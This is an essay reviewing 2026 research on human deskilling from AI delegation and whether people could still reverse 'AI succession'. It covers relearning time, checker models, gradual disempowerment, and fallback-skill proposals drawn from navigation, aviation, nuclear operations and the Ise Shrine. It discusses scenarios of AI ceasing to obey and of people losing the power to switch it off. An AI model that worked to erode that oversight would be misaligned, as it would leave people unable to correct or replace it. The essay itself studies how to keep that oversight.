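*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people can safely lose a skill if they delegate it to something reliable and the skill matters in only a few important situations. The AI in Liu's experiments failed this test because it disappeared without warning. People who had used it then solved 57 per cent of their fraction problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had it. The test works well for calculators but less well for succession, because people might want to refuse even a perfectly reliable AI if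 they decided they would rather run things themselves.

People would still need judgement during a long reflection. MacAskill would like AI to supply moral arguments while people decide which are right, at least until people have handed over more of the deciding, perhaps over a very long time. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) warns that people who outsource their decisions may become less able to make them. If they could no longer tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, the AI would in effect be choosing for them, even though they still had the final say.

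### Could people relearn in time?

Suppose that people decide against succession after a long reflection lasting three centuries, and that relearning all the essential work takes another 30 years. If the AI keeps working while they learn, they can take the 30 years, and they might learn faster with AI as a tutor. In this case, the fourth step of the argument fails.

In an emergency, however, when the AI fails or people have to switch it off, a year's stored supply of whatever it provides would leave them 29 years short. Gan and Gan make the general point that "a promise to retrain is not a reserve", because training that begins when the trouble starts can't help with decisions people must make before it takes effect.

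Some writers think that people might not recover a lost skill even with unlimited time. In the model in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), removing the AI cannot restore a skill that has fallen close to zero, because the model assumes that people learn in proportion to the skill they still have. But people worked out how the Romans hot-mixed concrete with no surviving Roman builders to learn from.

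So the argument that lost skills make AI succession hard to reverse is much stronger if people give up AI in a hurry than if they do it in an orderly way. A planned reversal needs governments that can stick to a plan for decades and AI that keeps cooperating with people who are preparing to do without it. Relearning skills can't secure that cooperation, which depends on whether people can control AI.

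### Keeping AI as a tool

Perhaps people could refuse succession without taking any work back, by letting AI run factories and hospitals while keeping the right to decide what that work is for. They already depend on electric pumps for water without giving up control to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly links the danger of permanent disempowerment to people permanently losing the means to challenge and revise what AI does, rather than to AI taking over a task.

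This is a serious objection to the second step. If AI stays obedient, people need far less skill than the argument implies. They must be able to tell whether the AI is running a power grid as they asked, and to replace the AI if it isn't, but they don't need to be able to run the grid by hand. Several independent AI systems would help, because people could reject one and keep the others.

But people can also lose the skill of checking. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker, and compare a weak checker with a strong one. While it works, the strong checker raises the share of errors caught from 86.8 to 99.3 per cent. The staff have so little to add that the organisation stops giving them routine practice. When the strong checker fails, they catch only 21.5 per cent of errors at first, compared with 75 per cent in the organisation with the weak checker.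 The organisation starts retraining at once, and after ten periods the gap has shrunk to about six percentage points.

These figures come from a model with invented settings. Managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because failures are rare, which is sensible for many businesses but less so for a society that wants to be sure it could notice if its AI stopped obeying.

People who make this objection and people who accept the argument therefore disagree mainly about how likely AI is to remain under control. Lost skill matters little if control is certain, but if control could fail, people would need the skill exactly when they could no longer treat AI as a tool.

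### Power and will

People could also keep their skills and still be unable to refuse. This is closer to the worry of Kulveit and colleagues, who write mostly about influence. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought. That need forces them to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. As AI replaces human work, both kinds of influence weaken. The systems may then drift away from what people want, and trouble in one can spread to another, as when companies enriched by AI use their money to shape the law.

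Governments funded mainly by oil already depend less on their citizens, and a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might too, even if its citizens hadn't lost any skills. Workers who strike have leverage because their employer needs them. If AI can do their jobs, they lose that leverage even if they are as skilled as ever.

Preserved skill is worth less if people have lost the power to reverse course. Upkeep was worth 50 in the first row of the table, but it would be worth 10 if people who wanted to reverse course had only a 20 per cent chance of getting their way. The writer Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, similarly argues that preserving options for later generations helps only if careful people are in control by then, and that such people will probably have avoided most of the bad outcomes anyway. Gloor was discussing efforts to prevent extinction, and still thought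 that option value counted for something.

A threat to switch off an AI system is credible only if people can manage without it, so preserving essential skills preserves some bargaining power over the AI and whoever owns it. People may need those skills to make use of votes, property or control of the army, but the skills can't replace them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* may also overstate how smoothly this would happen. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose influence. If progress were uneven, with visible failures, people would have chances to notice what they had lost and rebuild some of it.

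Finally, people might lose the wish to refuse. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell feared that they would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", and proposed a culture that valued autonomy and ability. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks the main danger is instead that people will stop caring about things. On this view, caring consists of skills that need practice, such as putting a vague concern into words or committing to something without knowing how it will turn out. If an AI drafts every argument and recommends the best option, people lose the chance to practice these skills. Rousse's account is philosophical and includes no measurements, so it can't show that this is happening.

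If people did stop caring, the formula for option value would give a misleading answer, because *p* would fall and so would the apparent value of keeping up their skills. This would happen whether people had concluded after long thought that succession would be good or had just lost interest in the question. Anyone who uses the formula for this purpose should probably define *p* as the chance that people would have good reason to reverse course, whether or not they still wanted to.

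### Sextants, cockpits and a shrine

Some organisations already maintain skills that they rarely or never need. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation, finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s because satellites did the job faster and more accurately. The Academy brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellite system. The new lessons took only about three hours, which is enough to teach the principles but not to match the skill of a navigator who used a sextant every day.

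The Navy could easily resume teaching celestial navigation because the skill had survived elsewhere. Merchant officers still had to learn it for their licences, and publishers still printed the tables that navigators need. If the Navy had needed to rediscover the method and calculate its own tables, restarting would have taken much longer.

Airlines have tried to preserve pilots' manual flying skills through regular use. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often, after an increase in handling errors. Some evidence supports this advice. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. But the researchers did not assign pilots to practise, so keener or more able pilots may have flown by hand more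 often.

But it is unclear whether the guidance changed anything. In 2016 government auditors found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flight, and could not easily find out how often they practised it. American nuclear regulators are stricter. They require reactor operators to work a minimum number of shifts, test them every year, and make them practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary. This is a better model for emergency skills, because ordinary shifts give no practice in them.

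The Ise Shrine in Japan is one of the few examples of craft skills being preserved on the timescale of a long reflection. Carpenters have rebuilt its main buildings since 690, normally every twenty years, on a plot beside the old ones. This interval is short enough for a carpenter to learn at one rebuilding, do skilled work at the next, and perhaps supervise a third. The 62nd rebuilding, in 2013, cost more than 50 billion yen (roughly half a billion dollars), or about $25 million a year over twenty years to maintain the buildings, their treasures and the crafts that produce them.

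Even at Ise, civil wars stopped the rebuilding for more than 120 years in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, far longer than anyone's career. It resumed, presumably with the help of carpenters who had gone on building elsewhere, and historians think some details of the design changed. The shrine is evidence both that people can maintain a craft for over a thousand years and that skilled workers in a related trade can revive it after a long break.

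Ise's worshippers also want the rebuilding for its own sake, so nobody proposes to save money by leaving it to a machine. Human skills kept as a backup for AI would lack that advantage. Like the skills the Navy and the airlines keep, they would be insurance, which managers are often tempted to cut after a few years without needing it.

### Proposals from 2026

Most recent proposals for keeping human fallback skill apply to single organisations. Gan and Gan suggest copying the reactor rules for people who check AI's work. Staff would do a minimum amount of checking unaided, take regular tests on material with planted errors, and return under supervision if they fell below the standard. Managers would also have to measure how fast skill fades and how long training takes, then keep a reserve large enough to cover the training period.

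In their model, an organisation with the strongest checker has costs of 0.701 per period. Keeping enough skill in reserve to catch half of all errors without the checker adds 0.106, for a total of 0.807. This is still about a third below the 1.203 it would pay with a medium-strength checker. The organisation could also accept more false alarms during a failure. If staff flagged 20 per cent of good work instead of 5 per cent, they would catch 50.6 per cent of errors at the start of the failure instead of 21.5 per cent, with no extra training.

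This proposal has the best evidence, though all of it is indirect. The method of measuring detection is well established, and the reactor rules are in force. Gan and Gan also cite medical research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training, which suggests that organisations can maintain some skills without keeping the original job. But nobody has tested the full scheme in a workplace that uses AI, and Gan and Gan call for a study that follows staff over time.

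Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, want organisations to score each role before they automate it. The score for tacit knowledge is

0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *IR* + 0.3 × *CM*,

where *κ* is how much of the role people can write down, *IR* is how irreversible the loss would be, and *CM* is how critical the role is. Each runs from 0 to 1. A role that scores 0.70 or more stays with a person. The weights come from a consensus within the AI lab of the bank Santander, and the three have applied the protocol only to simplified examples.

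One of those examples shows how much the result depends on the threshold. A senior role that requires five years' experience and a lot of expert judgement, and in which mistakes are costly, scores only about 0.56, too low for tacit knowledge to rule out automation. The protocol's assumed rise of 0.03 a year would take the score to about 0.71 after five years, just over the threshold. Under the protocol, the bank should then keep a person in a role that it might have automated five years earlier. To calculate the score, the bank must also estimate how irreversible the loss would be, which is the hardest thing to know in advance.

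*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) focuses more on beginners. It proposes software that tracks what junior staff can do and gives them tasks slightly beyond that, even if AI could do those tasks faster. This would address never-skilling directly. The Taiwanese programming course, in which students learned more when software chose exercises to suit them, gives the proposal some indirect support. But the proposal is untested, and a firm has more reason than a school to give a task to whoever will finish it soonest.

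Other proposals would at least reveal a decline. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how many important decisions people still make. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, had already suggested monitoring abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span across whole populations. Such figures would be useful, but they could miss the loss of specialist skills, such as restarting a power station.

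All of these schemes depend on somebody being willing to pay for them. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm from its errors keeps less than a quarter of the skill it would keep if it bore all the harm. The ability to refuse succession would benefit everyone, so each firm would bear only a tiny part of the harm from losing it and would have very little reason to preserve it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors, but they expect measures that limit AI's influence to work mostly as stopgaps. The more such measures cost, the more firms will try to get around them, and countries that adopt them may fall behind countries that don't.
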